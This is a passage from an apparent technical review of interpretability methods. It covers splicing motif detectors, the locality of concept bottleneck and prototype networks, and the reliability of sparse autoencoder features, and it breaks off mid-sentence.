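In the Sparling paper, Gupta and colleagues repeated the task without the fixed motifs. The detector was a plain convolutional network like the one that had computed the corrections, and the second network had SpliceAI's architecture. They left the splice-site sequences out of the evaluation because a network can easily learn them from the labels. They compared four trained networks with ten runs of a matched random baseline.

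The trained networks beat the baseline on confusion, meaning that their channels corresponded to particular proteins more often than chance would predict. They also had fewer false positives than random marks did, but more false negatives. Gupta and colleagues suspect that duplicates caused the extra false negatives by using up marks that random placement would have spread over more sites.

The detectors therefore learned something about the proteins from the labels, but far too little for the map to be read as a list of binding sites. The reference sites in this comparison must also be estimates, because nobody has a complete list of the true sites in the genome.

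### Why the theorem does not apply

Non-Overlapping, the assumption that motif cells never overlap, fails by a wide margin. A density of 0.18% in each of 79 channels gives 0.14 marks per nucleotide, or one every 7 nucleotides. With a 21-nucleotide footprint, a motif cell is 41 nucleotides wide and would contain about six marks on average, but under the assumption it could contain only one. Even at 11 nucleotides per site, the sites would add up to 1.6 times the length of the RNA, so many must overlap. The team chose this density to limit information, and the true density may be lower. It would have to be about six times lower for the motif cells to fit without overlapping, and the sites would then also need to be almost evenly spaced.

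The proof fails when binding sites overlap. It compares two inputs that differ only in one motif, but changing a nucleotide shared by two binding sites can create or destroy both. The counting step also fails because it requires disjoint cells.

Motif-Sufficiency is the assumption that the contents of separate windows are independent once the layout is fixed. Overlap breaks this assumption too, because two windows that share five nucleotides can't have independent contents. The assumption would probably fail even without overlaps, because exons also encode proteins, which affects which letters appear throughout an exon, including between binding sites. A detector could mark typical coding sequence, and the second network could use those marks to find exons without any information about binding. In DigitCircle, the background contains no such clue to the label.

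The requirement that every kind of motif affects the label is also doubtful. Some of the 79 proteins may not regulate splicing, in which case no amount of splicing data would reveal their sites. Others belong to families with nearly the same binding preferences. If two proteins bind the same sequences and have the same effect, the labels contain no information that distinguishes them.

The fixed motifs partly replace these assumptions. They assign each channel to a protein in advance and limit where its marks can go, so the splicing data are needed only to refine their placement.

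### How pooling decides what a filter learns

Biologists often read motifs directly from the first layer of a convolutional network, where each filter looks like a scoring table for a short sequence. This works only if each filter learns a whole motif. The practice goes back to DeepBind, an early network, according to *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions* (2026).

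Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, found that this depends on the layers after the filter. They inserted one to five motifs into random DNA sequences of 200 letters and trained networks to predict which of 12 proteins had a motif present. All the networks in the table had 30 first-layer filters, each 19 letters wide. The networks differed in the width of the first max-pooling window, and a second pooling layer compensated so that the final layers always received the same number of inputs. Koo and Eddy then repeated the experiment on real DNA and compared the filters from that experiment with the same proteins' known motifs.

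| First pooling window | AUC, synthetic | Filters matching a true motif | AUC, real DNA | Filters matching an expected motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 0.7% | 0.918 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 0.7% | 0.911 | 10.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 12.7% | 0.907 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 97.3% | 0.903 | 75.3% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98.0% | 0.903 | 74.7% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 88.0% | 0.889 | 74.0% |

On the synthetic data, networks with pooling windows of 1 and 25 were equally accurate, but almost none of the filters matched a true motif with a window of 1, while almost all did with a window of 25. Suppose one filter detects CAC and another GTG. A window of 1 means no pooling, so the second layer can use the exact positions of the matches to distinguish CACGTG from GTGCAC. A window of 25 removes those positions, so the second layer can't distinguish the two sequences, and the network can succeed only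 if a single filter learns the whole motif.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When Koo and Eddy kept the pooling window at 2 but narrowed the second layer's filters to a width of 1, so that they could not join neighbouring pieces, 75% of the first-layer filters matched true motifs. In a network with three convolutional layers and pooling only after the third, the share of filters that matched was 0% in the first layer, 0.6% in the second and 89% in the third, so whole motifs appeared in the last layer before pooling discarded their positions.

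Sparling's threshold has a similar effect, because if the network can't assemble a motif after the bottleneck, the motif has to be complete before it. Pooling limits information about position and the threshold limits the number of marks, but neither guarantees that a feature is correct. Koo and Eddy also warn against checking filters only against a database of known motifs. With a pooling window of 4, 45% of the filters matched a motif in the database, but only 13% matched one that was actually in the data.

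### Detectors with a single layer

Another way to get readable motifs is to restrict the detector to one convolutional layer and design the rest of the network around it. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) does this for DNA and adds a penalty when two different filters respond to the same letters. The penalty discourages two filters from learning the same motif or each learning part of one. An attention network then combines the activations, and its attention scores can be traced to individual motifs.

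In comparisons by Tseng and colleagues, this network generally missed the fewest known motifs and found the fewest spurious ones. It also predicted better than a standard convolutional network on simulated data. On experimental data it was competitive but did not beat the standard network, which they attribute to other informative signals, such as the overall share of G and C. The penalty amounts to a soft version of Non-Overlapping. It makes sense if overlapping activations are mostly duplicates, but for splicing it would also discourage a network from marking the sites of two proteins that compete for the same nucleotides.

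Liao, Sudarshan and Regev (2023), in *Deciphering RNA splicing logic with interpretable machine learning*, avoided some of the problems of genomic data by building over 300,000 artificial genes that were identical except for a random 70-nucleotide exon. They put these genes into human cells and measured how often the cells included each exon. The random exons don't encode proteins, and the sequence around them never changes, so a detector can't use the clues found in real exons. Binding sites can still overlap, and a single nucleotide often contributed to several filters.

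Their network uses one-layer filters 6 or 30 nucleotides wide. It adds up the strengths of all filters that favour inclusion, subtracts those that favour skipping, and converts the difference into a predicted inclusion rate. It was about as accurate as two standard neural networks on the same data. Most of its filters matched known binding motifs, but two long ones, both favouring skipping, did not. One responded to short stem loops, where the RNA folds back and pairs with itself, and the other to long stretches with few Gs.

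Liao and colleagues tested stem loops and G-poor stretches in cells. In five exons with a stem loop, a single mutation that broke the pairing increased inclusion, and a second mutation that restored the pairing returned inclusion to about its original level. In four exons with a G-poor stretch, changing one C to a G increased inclusion. These experiments are more convincing than a match with a database because they change the proposed feature and measure the effect in cells.

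Gupta and colleagues point out that both designs depend on a very simple detector, whereas Sparling allows any local function. It is unclear how much that freedom matters for binding sites. In the 2024 study, a neural network with an 11-nucleotide footprint predicted laboratory binding no better than the fixed scoring tables, and only wider footprints improved the predictions. The benefit is clearer for stem loops, because a one-layer filter adds up a separate score for each letter and so can't detect whether two distant letters pair. The network of Liao and colleagues could find stem loops because it also received a prediction of how the RNA folds.

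More recent work on splicing still relies on measured motifs to identify proteins. *KATMAP infers splicing factor activity and regulatory targets from knockdown data* (2025) uses a protein's binding motif to explain which exons change when biologists reduce the amount of that protein. The method also accepts motifs discovered from the splicing data alone, but according to the paper these are harder to interpret, because reducing one protein can disturb others and the motif may belong to one of them. Work aimed mainly at prediction has moved towards longer context. In *SpliceSelectNet*, Miyachi and Nakai (2026) use a hierarchical transformer to capture long-range dependencies, though they also list poor interpretability among the weaknesses of many existing models.

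## Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks: detectors that see the whole image

In the splicing model, laboratory measurements gave each channel its meaning before training. A concept bottleneck model uses human labels for this instead. One network, g, takes an image and predicts which of k named concepts, such as "white tail" or "red fruit", are present. A second, usually very simple network, f, predicts the final label from these k predictions alone. If the model mistakes a cherry for an apple, a user can look for the incorrect concept prediction and correct it.

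A prototype network compares parts of an image with stored patches from training images, and explains its prediction with pairs of patches that supposedly look alike. In most versions of concept bottlenecks and prototype networks, each output can depend on the entire image, even though people read the outputs as findings about particular parts of it.

### Testing whether a concept score is local

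Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define a concept's local region Lⱼ(x) as a minimal set of input features that fully predicts concept j in image x. For "red fruit", this would be the pixels of the fruit and none of the background. Read literally, the definition can pick out the wrong region when concepts are correlated. If a bird's head always revealed the colour of its tail, the head could count as the local region of "white tail". The team avoids this in its experiments by using known positions of objects and body parts.

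They measure locality in three ways:

- **Leakage** is the largest change in a concept's prediction that one can cause by altering only pixels outside its region. Formally, it is the average over concepts of max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|, where x′ can be any image that agrees with x on Lⱼ(x). A gradient-based search looks for the worst x′.
- **Intervention** compares x with other real images that have the same label for concept j, and takes the largest difference in the prediction. It fixes the label but not the pixels of the region, so even a perfectly local predictor can do badly if it finds some tails harder to recognise than others.
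- **Masking** blanks out one region and records the average change in the prediction. The change should be large for the concept's own region and small for the region of an unrelated concept.

The first experiments used synthetic images with one, two, four or eight objects, each a triangle or a square. Each location had two concepts, "is square" and "is triangle". The shapes were independent, so one object gave no information about another and there was no shortcut to learn. Convolutional concept predictors with three to seven layers all reached perfect accuracy, but leakage was at least 0.4 for every network on every dataset, and above 0.9 for all the seven-layer networks. The concept scores were therefore functionally dependent on other regions, even though the contents of the regions were statistically independent.

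This is mainly a worst-case failure. Each location in the training images contains a triangle or a square, so training never penalises a network for responding to some other pattern there, and the search for x′ can find such patterns. Adding a penalty for large changes lowered the leakage, but the team could still find slightly altered images with leakage near 1. Ordinary changes, such as blanking out an unrelated object, had much less effect. They changed the seven-layer network's predictions by 0.052 on average, compared with 0.5 for blanking out the concept's own object.

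Deeper networks leaked more, even when Raman and colleagues held the number of parameters or the footprint of the convolutional layers constant. They conclude that depth matters more than footprint size. This applies only to footprints that extend beyond the concept's region, because otherwise leakage would be exactly zero at any depth. In fully connected networks, wider layers tended to increase leakage, but extra depth generally didn't.

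### Birds without tails

The other two datasets contain photographs. CUB has 200 bird species and 112 concepts, such as wing colour. COCO has everyday scenes, and the team used ten kinds of object in them as concepts. The table gives the masking results, including those for three newer designs. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector, and a ProbCBM represents it by a probability distribution over vectors. A label-free model uses concepts proposed by a language model and needs no concept labels.

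| Data | Model | Label accuracy | Change, own region masked | Change, unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Standard | 100% | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic | CEM | 100% | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Synthetic | ProbCBM | 100% | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | Standard | 67.1% | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free | 74.6% | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 68.1% | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 68.2% | 0.008 | 0.007 |
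| COCO | Standard | 83.9% | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 83.6% | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 83.3% | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, it made almost no difference which part of the bird the team masked. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour with the tail masked, presumably by using the head and body. Replacing the black masks with average colours gave similar results.

Raman and colleagues also prove a theorem to explain why this can happen. Suppose some concepts are known perfectly, and s clues among them point to the value of another concept. Each clue is present in at least a fraction β of images and, when present, is right with probability at least 1 − α. Then a predictor that goes through the clues in order and follows the first one present has an error of at most α + (1 − β)ˢ. With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and ten clues, this bound is 7.8%.

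The proof multiplies the probabilities that the clues are absent, which is valid only if the clues are independent, but the theorem does not assume independence. If the ten clues are copies of one another, all of them are absent from 70% of images, not 2.8%. If the unknown concept is a coin toss in those images, no predictor that uses only the clues can have an error below 35%. The bound is therefore wrong as stated, but if concepts are correlated strongly enough, a predictor can still be accurate about one of them without using any pixels from its region.

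### What reduces the failure

More varied training data seemed to help. When the team trained on half of the available concept combinations instead of a quarter, the intervention metric fell to 0.06 on the eight-object images and 0.14 on CUB and COCO. Including more combinations also added training images, so some of the gain may come from having more data. As in the motif theorem and dictionary learning, variety matters because two features that always appear together cannot be told apart.

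Changes to the training procedure did little to reduce leakage. On the synthetic images, networks that had trained long enough to reach perfect accuracy had a leakage of at least 0.9. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered leakage to 0.5 but also reduced accuracy. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data, left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9.

Raman and colleagues also recommend smaller networks and, where possible, CEMs or ProbCBMs. Their results give little support for using CEMs or ProbCBMs. On the synthetic images, these two designs reduced leakage from 1.0 to 0.72 and 0.64, but masking an unrelated object affected them six to seven times as much as it affected the standard model. On CUB, their scores hardly changed whichever part was masked. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From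 on CUB*, interpret this as insensitivity to the concept's region. That seems right, and it means the stable scores are not an improvement, since a "white tail" score should change when the tail is masked.

Their audit also identified the labels as a cause. In the standard version of CUB, a majority vote gives every image of a species the same concept labels, even when the relevant part is out of sight. These labels match the individual images' annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A predictor that detected only visible features would therefore be counted as wrong almost a fifth of the time, and it could score better by recognising the species and predicting its usual features.

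Saralajew and colleagues then replaced a ResNet-50 with a BagNet, so that each concept score came from a single small patch. The accuracy of a separate classifier that predicted species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. A classifier given the human annotations of each image reached 37.5%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling on the accuracy possible from the concepts alone, but the comparison suggests that most of the extra species information in the ResNet-50's scores had come from outside the patches.

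Small footprints made it possible to see which patch produced each score, but what the score measured still depended on the labels. With the species-wide labels, the local detectors used the head as a proxy for concepts about the body, wings and tail. A patch showing a distinctive head predicts the species' usual tail colour at least as well as a patch of tail does, and nothing in the training objective favours the tail.

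One can also train a network to use the right region by adding losses, as *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) does. Saralajew and colleagues point out that such methods encourage locality without guaranteeing it.

### Is context legitimate evidence?

One could reply that a good predictor should use context. If a branch hides a bird's tail, an ornithologist can still infer the tail's colour from the species, and a network that doesn't do this loses useful information. Saralajew and colleagues agree that extra accuracy isn't always a defect, and cite an argument by Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage can even be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, provided the leakage is properly localised.

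Raman and colleagues reply that using context makes the explanation untrustworthy, even if it makes the prediction more accurate. The two sides disagree partly because "white tail" can mean either that a white tail is visible in the picture or that the bird probably has one. Context is good evidence for the second claim but not for the first, and a user who sees only a score of 0.9 cannot tell which claim the score refers to.

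The difference matters when someone corrects a concept. Suppose the "white tail" score tracks the species, and f uses it as evidence about the species. A user who lowers the score because the tail is dark then unintentionally changes f's evidence about the species. Context also leads to double counting. If the head determines both the "black head" and "white tail" scores, f may count one piece of evidence twice. And context is least reliable for unusual birds, for which an explanation would be most useful. A model could avoid much of this by reporting what is visible separately from what it infers.

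In medicine, evidence from outside the expected region can be unrelated to the disease. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a brain scan dataset in which information outside the tumour can be used to predict its type. A model could still rely on that information even if its heatmap overlaps the tumour, because overlap measures agreement with a doctor's outline, not what the output depends on.

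### How a prototype network produces its boxes

ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the model for most prototype networks. It works in four steps.

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a small grid of vectors.
2. The model compares every vector with every prototype. If their distance is d, the similarity is log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant, so it is large when the vectors nearly coincide and close to zero when they are far apart.
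3. The highest similarity anywhere in the grid becomes the prototype's score.
4. A linear layer combines the scores into a prediction. Initially, a prototype counts for its own class with weight 1 and against the others with weight −0.5.

During training, the model replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training image of the same class, so that each prototype can be shown as a real picture. To show where a prototype matched, the model enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the image, keeps the top 10% of pixels (or 5% in some versions) and draws a box around them.

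The enlarged map shows where the matching vector sits in the grid, but not which pixels determined its value. In a 224×224 image with a 7×7 grid, each grid position corresponds to a square of 32×32 pixels, or 2% of the image. But *This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) gives the footprint of ResNet-50 as 427×427 pixels, so the vector at each position can depend on every pixel. Enlarging the grid only interpolates between its values and adds no information about footprints. The size of the box doesn't indicate how many pixels the network used either, because the rule always keeps the same share of pixels.

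### Changing pixels outside the box

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found that the vectors of two patches can match even when the patches look different. After they added noise too faint for people to notice, a prototype showing a bird's head matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. They also trained a model on bird photographs after compressing half of the classes as low-quality JPEG files. Similarity scores for those classes fell sharply on uncompressed copies that look almost identical. The prototypes were partly detecting compression, which no picture of a matching patch would reveal. In the first experiment, they added the noise to the patches relevant to the scores, so it doesn't test whether the pixels outside a box matter.

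Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested this directly. For each CUB test image, they took the prototype with the highest score, left the pixels inside its box unchanged and searched for changes outside the box that would lower the score. If the score depended only on the box, these changes would not affect it. They also tried a remedy that blanks out random rectangles during training and, in most versions, penalizes changes in the similarity map when only the highlighted area remains visible. The table shows the results for four prototype networks with a ResNet-34 backbone. Each pair of numbers gives the accuracy before and after the changes outside the box.

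| Model | Fall in score | Accuracy | Fall in score, with remedy | Accuracy, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% → 68.2% | 1.7% | 76.5% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% → 75.8% | 0.1% | 82.6% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% → 76.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% → 70.4% | 1.7% | 82.9% → 78.0% |

The boxes also moved. For ProtoPNet, the old and new boxes overlapped by 76% on average (the shared area divided by the total area they cover). The remedy made all four networks more stable without reducing ordinary accuracy, but it left their footprints as large as before. A small fall in the score shows only that this search found no damaging change.

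A 24% fall in ProtoPNet's score is too large to ignore when a user assumes that the pixels outside the box do not matter, even if the centre of the network's footprint dominates on average. Work on effective receptive fields suggests that a trained network may give most weight to the centre, which would make the boxes roughly right. The benchmark gives this some indirect support, since the score fell by only 7.0% with VGG-16, which has a narrower footprint. But Sacha and colleagues did not measure how influence varies within the footprint, and the two backbones differ in other ways.

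### Prototypes with small footprints

A more reliable solution is to make the footprint small. *This actually looks like that* combines ProtoPNet with a BagNet backbone, so each prototype corresponds to a patch of exactly 33×33 pixels. The resulting Proto-BagNet detects drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans of the eye. It averages the five best matches for each prototype instead of using only the best one, because a scan can contain several drusen.

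An ophthalmologist could describe what each of the five disease prototypes showed, and all five came from areas with drusen. On 40 annotated scans, 84% of the best-matching patches contained drusen. The team then blanked out everything except the five best patches for each of the ten prototypes, leaving at most 22% of the image visible. The AUC barely changed, from 0.9916 on the original scans to 0.9918 on the blanked-out ones.

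The usual boxes were misleading even for this network. When the team drew them from the enlarged similarity map, the boxes surrounded almost the entire retina, although each match depended on a 33×33 patch. When the patch that determines a match is known, one can draw that patch instead.

Proto-BagNet classified 96.8% of the 498 test scans correctly, compared with 99.8% for ProtoPNet and 99.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. It missed about 15 of the 248 scans with drusen, while ProtoPNet missed one, though Djoumessi and colleagues call the accuracies comparable. The small footprint probably accounts for only part of the gap. A BagNet without prototypes has the same footprint and reached 98.8%, and the team says that some of its other changes, such as the sparsity penalty, can also reduce accuracy. Drusen are an easy case because they fit inside the patch. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*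 (2023), which also maps prototypes to pixels through their footprints, describes a "Goldilocks" zone in which the footprint is small enough to localise a part but large enough to classify well.

Another option is to cut the image into parts before the network processes them. *ProtoMask* (2025) does this with segmentation masks. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, do it for vision transformers, where attention can bring in information from anywhere in the image. They first tested five existing part and prototype models on CUB. After they replaced a part's pixels with noise, a blurred copy or the average colour, between 62% and 108% of the evidence for that part remained. Some of this evidence may come from the altered part itself, since a blurred part can still be informative. When they used the average colour, however, their own isolated model kept only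 5.9% of the evidence.

Encoding each part without the rest of the image lowered the accuracy of the five models by 33 to 82 percentage points. This drop exaggerates how much the models need context, because they had never trained on isolated parts. After retraining, PDiscoFormer recovered from 55.9% to 85.1%, close to its original 88.8%, but others remained far below their original accuracy.

The team's own model, IsoPartFormer, processes each part separately and adds explicit terms for pairs of parts. On three datasets, it was 0.7 to 3.2 points less accurate than the same model with full attention. But its contribution scores for parts predicted the effect of removing them much better than the other models' scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.94 compared with at most 0.34.

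Tomczyk and colleagues describe each term as depending only on the patches it is credited to. This holds once the division into parts is fixed, but the model uses features of the surrounding image to set each part's boundaries, and it weights each part by its share of the whole object's area. Changing pixels outside a part can therefore alter its contribution by moving its boundary or changing its weight.

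## Sparse autoencoders on vision networks: sparse features without a guarantee

IsoPartFormer and the other models in the last section have interpretable parts built into them. A sparse autoencoder is instead trained to extract sparse features from the activations of an existing network. It needs no labels and leaves the network unchanged, so researchers can apply it to large models that they couldn't retrain. Much of the evidence on whether these features are reliable comes from language models and may not fully apply to vision.

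### Coding one position at a time

A feature map has a vector of activations at each position, with one number per channel. Let a be one of these vectors. The autoencoder has a dictionary of m features, usually many more than there are channels, and processes a in two steps.

1. The encoder computes a code z = σ(Wa + b), where σ sets most of the m entries to zero.
2. The decoder rebuilds the vector as â = Dz + b′. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so â is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant.

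Training minimises the squared reconstruction error ‖a − â‖², and some versions add a penalty on codes that are not sparse. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the common choices. The ReLU version uses an L1 penalty and fixes the length of D's columns, since otherwise rescaling could lower the penalty. TopK keeps the k largest entries of each code. BatchTopK keeps an average of k entries per vector across a batch, so some positions get more than others, and uses a fixed threshold after training. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

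A sparse autoencoder applies dictionary learning to a network's activations, with an encoder that computes the code directly instead of searching for it. The original network doesn't use this code to make its prediction. In Sparling, by contrast, the second network receives only the sparse map, so a missed digit usually leads to a wrong sequence. The autoencoder's reconstruction loss treats two features alike if they contribute equally to the activations, even if the network uses only one of them. The network may also rely on information in the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

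The sparsity limit also restricts the code less than it seems to. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on DINOv2-B, a vision transformer that represents each image by 261 vectors, 256 for a 16×16 grid of image patches and five with no position in the image. The dictionary has 32,000 features and explains over 88% of the variance with an average of eight active per vector. This is a density of only 0.025%, but it gives about 2,090 activations per image. By the information bound of Gupta and colleagues, the choice of active features can carry about 107 bits at each position. The entire DigitCircle map is limited to 90 bits and therefore has to summarise whole digits, but the DINOv2 code is not limited in this way.

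### The missing curve detectors

An early use of sparse autoencoders in vision was on InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier from 2014. Researchers had already studied its channels one by one, and the best understood were the curve detectors, each of which responds to curves of a particular orientation. Some orientations had no channel, and other channels responded to several unrelated things. One possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has channels by giving each feature its own combination of channels.

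*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) tested this with autoencoders trained on vectors from ten positions in each ImageNet image. Most positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, have small activations, so positions with large activations were sampled more often. In the layer with the curve detectors, the dictionary had eight times as many features as input channels. Gorton then measured how the features responded to artificial curves of known orientation and radius. Some matched the known curve detectors, while others responded to the orientations that no single channel covered, which the network represented only in combinations of channels.

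The autoencoder also split up channels with mixed responses. It divided one channel, which responded to curves in two very different orientations, mainly among three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with stronger L1 penalties. The double-curve feature then responded less strongly, and the single-curve features responded more strongly. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the features found depend on the strength of the penalty.

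Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents selected examples instead of a systematic evaluation. The main experiments covered only one of the layer's parallel branches to save computing time, but later tests showed that many features are probably spread over several. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), gives examples of features that are also spread across layers and concludes that understanding the whole network needs more work.

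### Different seeds, different features

If the features are properties of the network, two training runs of the autoencoder should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models. They trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order, so that only the random initial weights differed. They then paired each of the 32,768 features in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. A feature counted as shared if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

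Only 42% of the features met this standard. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one run had no counterpart in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones.

Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret. Perhaps the network has more features than one dictionary can hold, and each run finds a different subset. A single run would then find real features but not all of them. Or perhaps the runs divide the same activations in different ways, and neither division matches the features the network actually uses. We can't tell which explanation is right from the overlap figures alone.

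In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ran a similar test on patch vectors from DINOv2, a vision network, using a dictionary of 4,096 features with 40 active per vector. After pairing the features of two runs, they measured the average cosine similarity of the dictionaries and the overlap of the active features, which is the number active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one.

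| Autoencoder on DINOv2 | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| Also allows negative activations | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| Also penalises overlapping directions | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| Also uses a five-step encoder | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

Each row adds one change to the row above. An overlap of 0.519 means that two runs share about 27 of the 40 active features for the same patch, so about a third differ even when the dictionaries are fairly similar. The autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error was also the least consistent, so accurate reconstruction is not evidence that the features are identified.

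The penalty on overlapping directions raised the overlap on DINOv2 but lowered it from 0.631 to 0.526 on Pythia. On artificial data generated from a sparse dictionary with random directions, the version with all three changes reached 0.997. Nelson and colleagues therefore attribute the poor result on real activations mainly to the difficulty of training. Another possibility is that real activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions.

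### Larger dictionaries contain different features

A user also has to choose the dictionary's size. Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features on the language model GPT-2 Small, and two with 16,384 and 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B. They moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Some features lowered the error because they captured something the smaller dictionary had missed. Others raised it because they duplicated similar features already in the smaller dictionary, though they could replace those features. In the 1,536-feature dictionary, 657 features had no close match in the 768-feature one.

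A larger dictionary can add new features, but it can also merge features that a smaller one keeps separate. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features needs two active features for a blue square, one for the colour and one for the shape. A dictionary of nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. Both reconstruct the input perfectly, but the nine-feature dictionary gives a sparser code that no longer separates colour from shape.

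To see whether this happens in practice, the team trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder with 49,152 features. It explained 55% of the variance in these directions, using about four of its 2,304 components for each. The feature for Albert Einstein split into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy and German, among others. A language model given descriptions of a feature's components picked the right feature out of five in 73% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. Many of the features can therefore be divided further, but the components do not fully account for them, since 45% of the variance is unexplained. Leask and colleagues found no dictionary size that gives a complete list of indivisible features, so they recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

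### Too few active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that the number of active features per vector has a correct value, and that setting it too low makes the features themselves wrong. Researchers often treat this number instead as a trade-off, because a sparser code is easier to read but reconstructs less accurately.

Suppose features A and B often occur together, and the autoencoder may use only one feature per vector. A dictionary that contains A and B separately can rebuild only half of A + B, but one with a feature in the direction of A + B can rebuild the whole vector, so training favours the mixture. Features that rarely occur together cause the opposite problem, since each can acquire a negative component of the other.

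Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with 50 known features, 11 of which were active on average. An autoencoder with 11 active features learned all 50 correctly. One limited to five active features learned mixtures of them. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit, so a researcher choosing by reconstruction error would reject the correct dictionary. In a smaller test, they started the autoencoder at the correct solution but limited it to 1.8 active features instead of the true 2, and training moved it away from that solution. Allowing too many active features also produced mixtures, but the autoencoder still learned many features correctly.

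Lowering the limit gradually from 20 to 11 during training gave the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not fully repair the mixtures. Sparling's schedule also moves from dense to sparse, though for a different reason. DigitCircle is less prone to this mixing because no two digits are meant to share a motif cell, whereas an autoencoder has to separate many features in the same vector.

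The correct number of active features is unknown for a real network. In the artificial data, the average similarity between dictionary directions was lowest at the true number, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using this similarity as a guide. On the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it began to rise sharply below about 200 active features, and the features were also most useful for simple classification tasks at around that number. Many public autoencoders use fewer than 100. But the similarity can be nearly constant over a wide range, so it is better for ruling out values that are much too low than for finding the right one.

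These experiments did not include vision networks. The two DINOv2 studies used 8 and 40 active features per vector, and it is unclear whether either number is right. If 8 is too low, two runs with different seeds could agree closely on the same mixtures of features, because those mixtures give a lower loss in every run. Agreement between seeds is therefore necessary but not sufficient for identifying the true features.

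### When theorems guarantee recovery

Recent theorems give conditions under which an autoencoder recovers the true features. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simple autoencoder that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. They find that it generally fails to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

One example from Cui and colleagues has three features in a two-dimensional activation space, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If their true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the second and third mostly cancel, and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This code is sparser than the true one and rebuilds the activation exactly, but it misses the third feature and makes the second look weaker than the first. No better training method could fix this, because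 the amount that cancelled out cannot be recovered from the activation alone. Cui and colleagues prove that the correct solution is unique in the limit where almost every vector contains at most one active feature. The DINOv2 autoencoders, with 8 or 40 active features per vector, are far from that limit.

Other results allow several active features but restrict the dictionary. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves identifiability even when the number of features is unknown. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that each data point has a limited number of features and that the feature directions are nearly orthogonal.

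Nelson and colleagues show why a stable dictionary is not enough to determine which features are active. For instance, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, and also 0.25 times the first plus 1.25 times the third. Both codes use two features and reconstruct the vector exactly. Their impossibility theorem shows that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that uses every feature has an equally accurate alternative with different active features.

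To rule this out, they require the dictionary to nearly preserve the length of codes. Take the features active in either of two codes that occur in the data. For every vector v that uses only those features,

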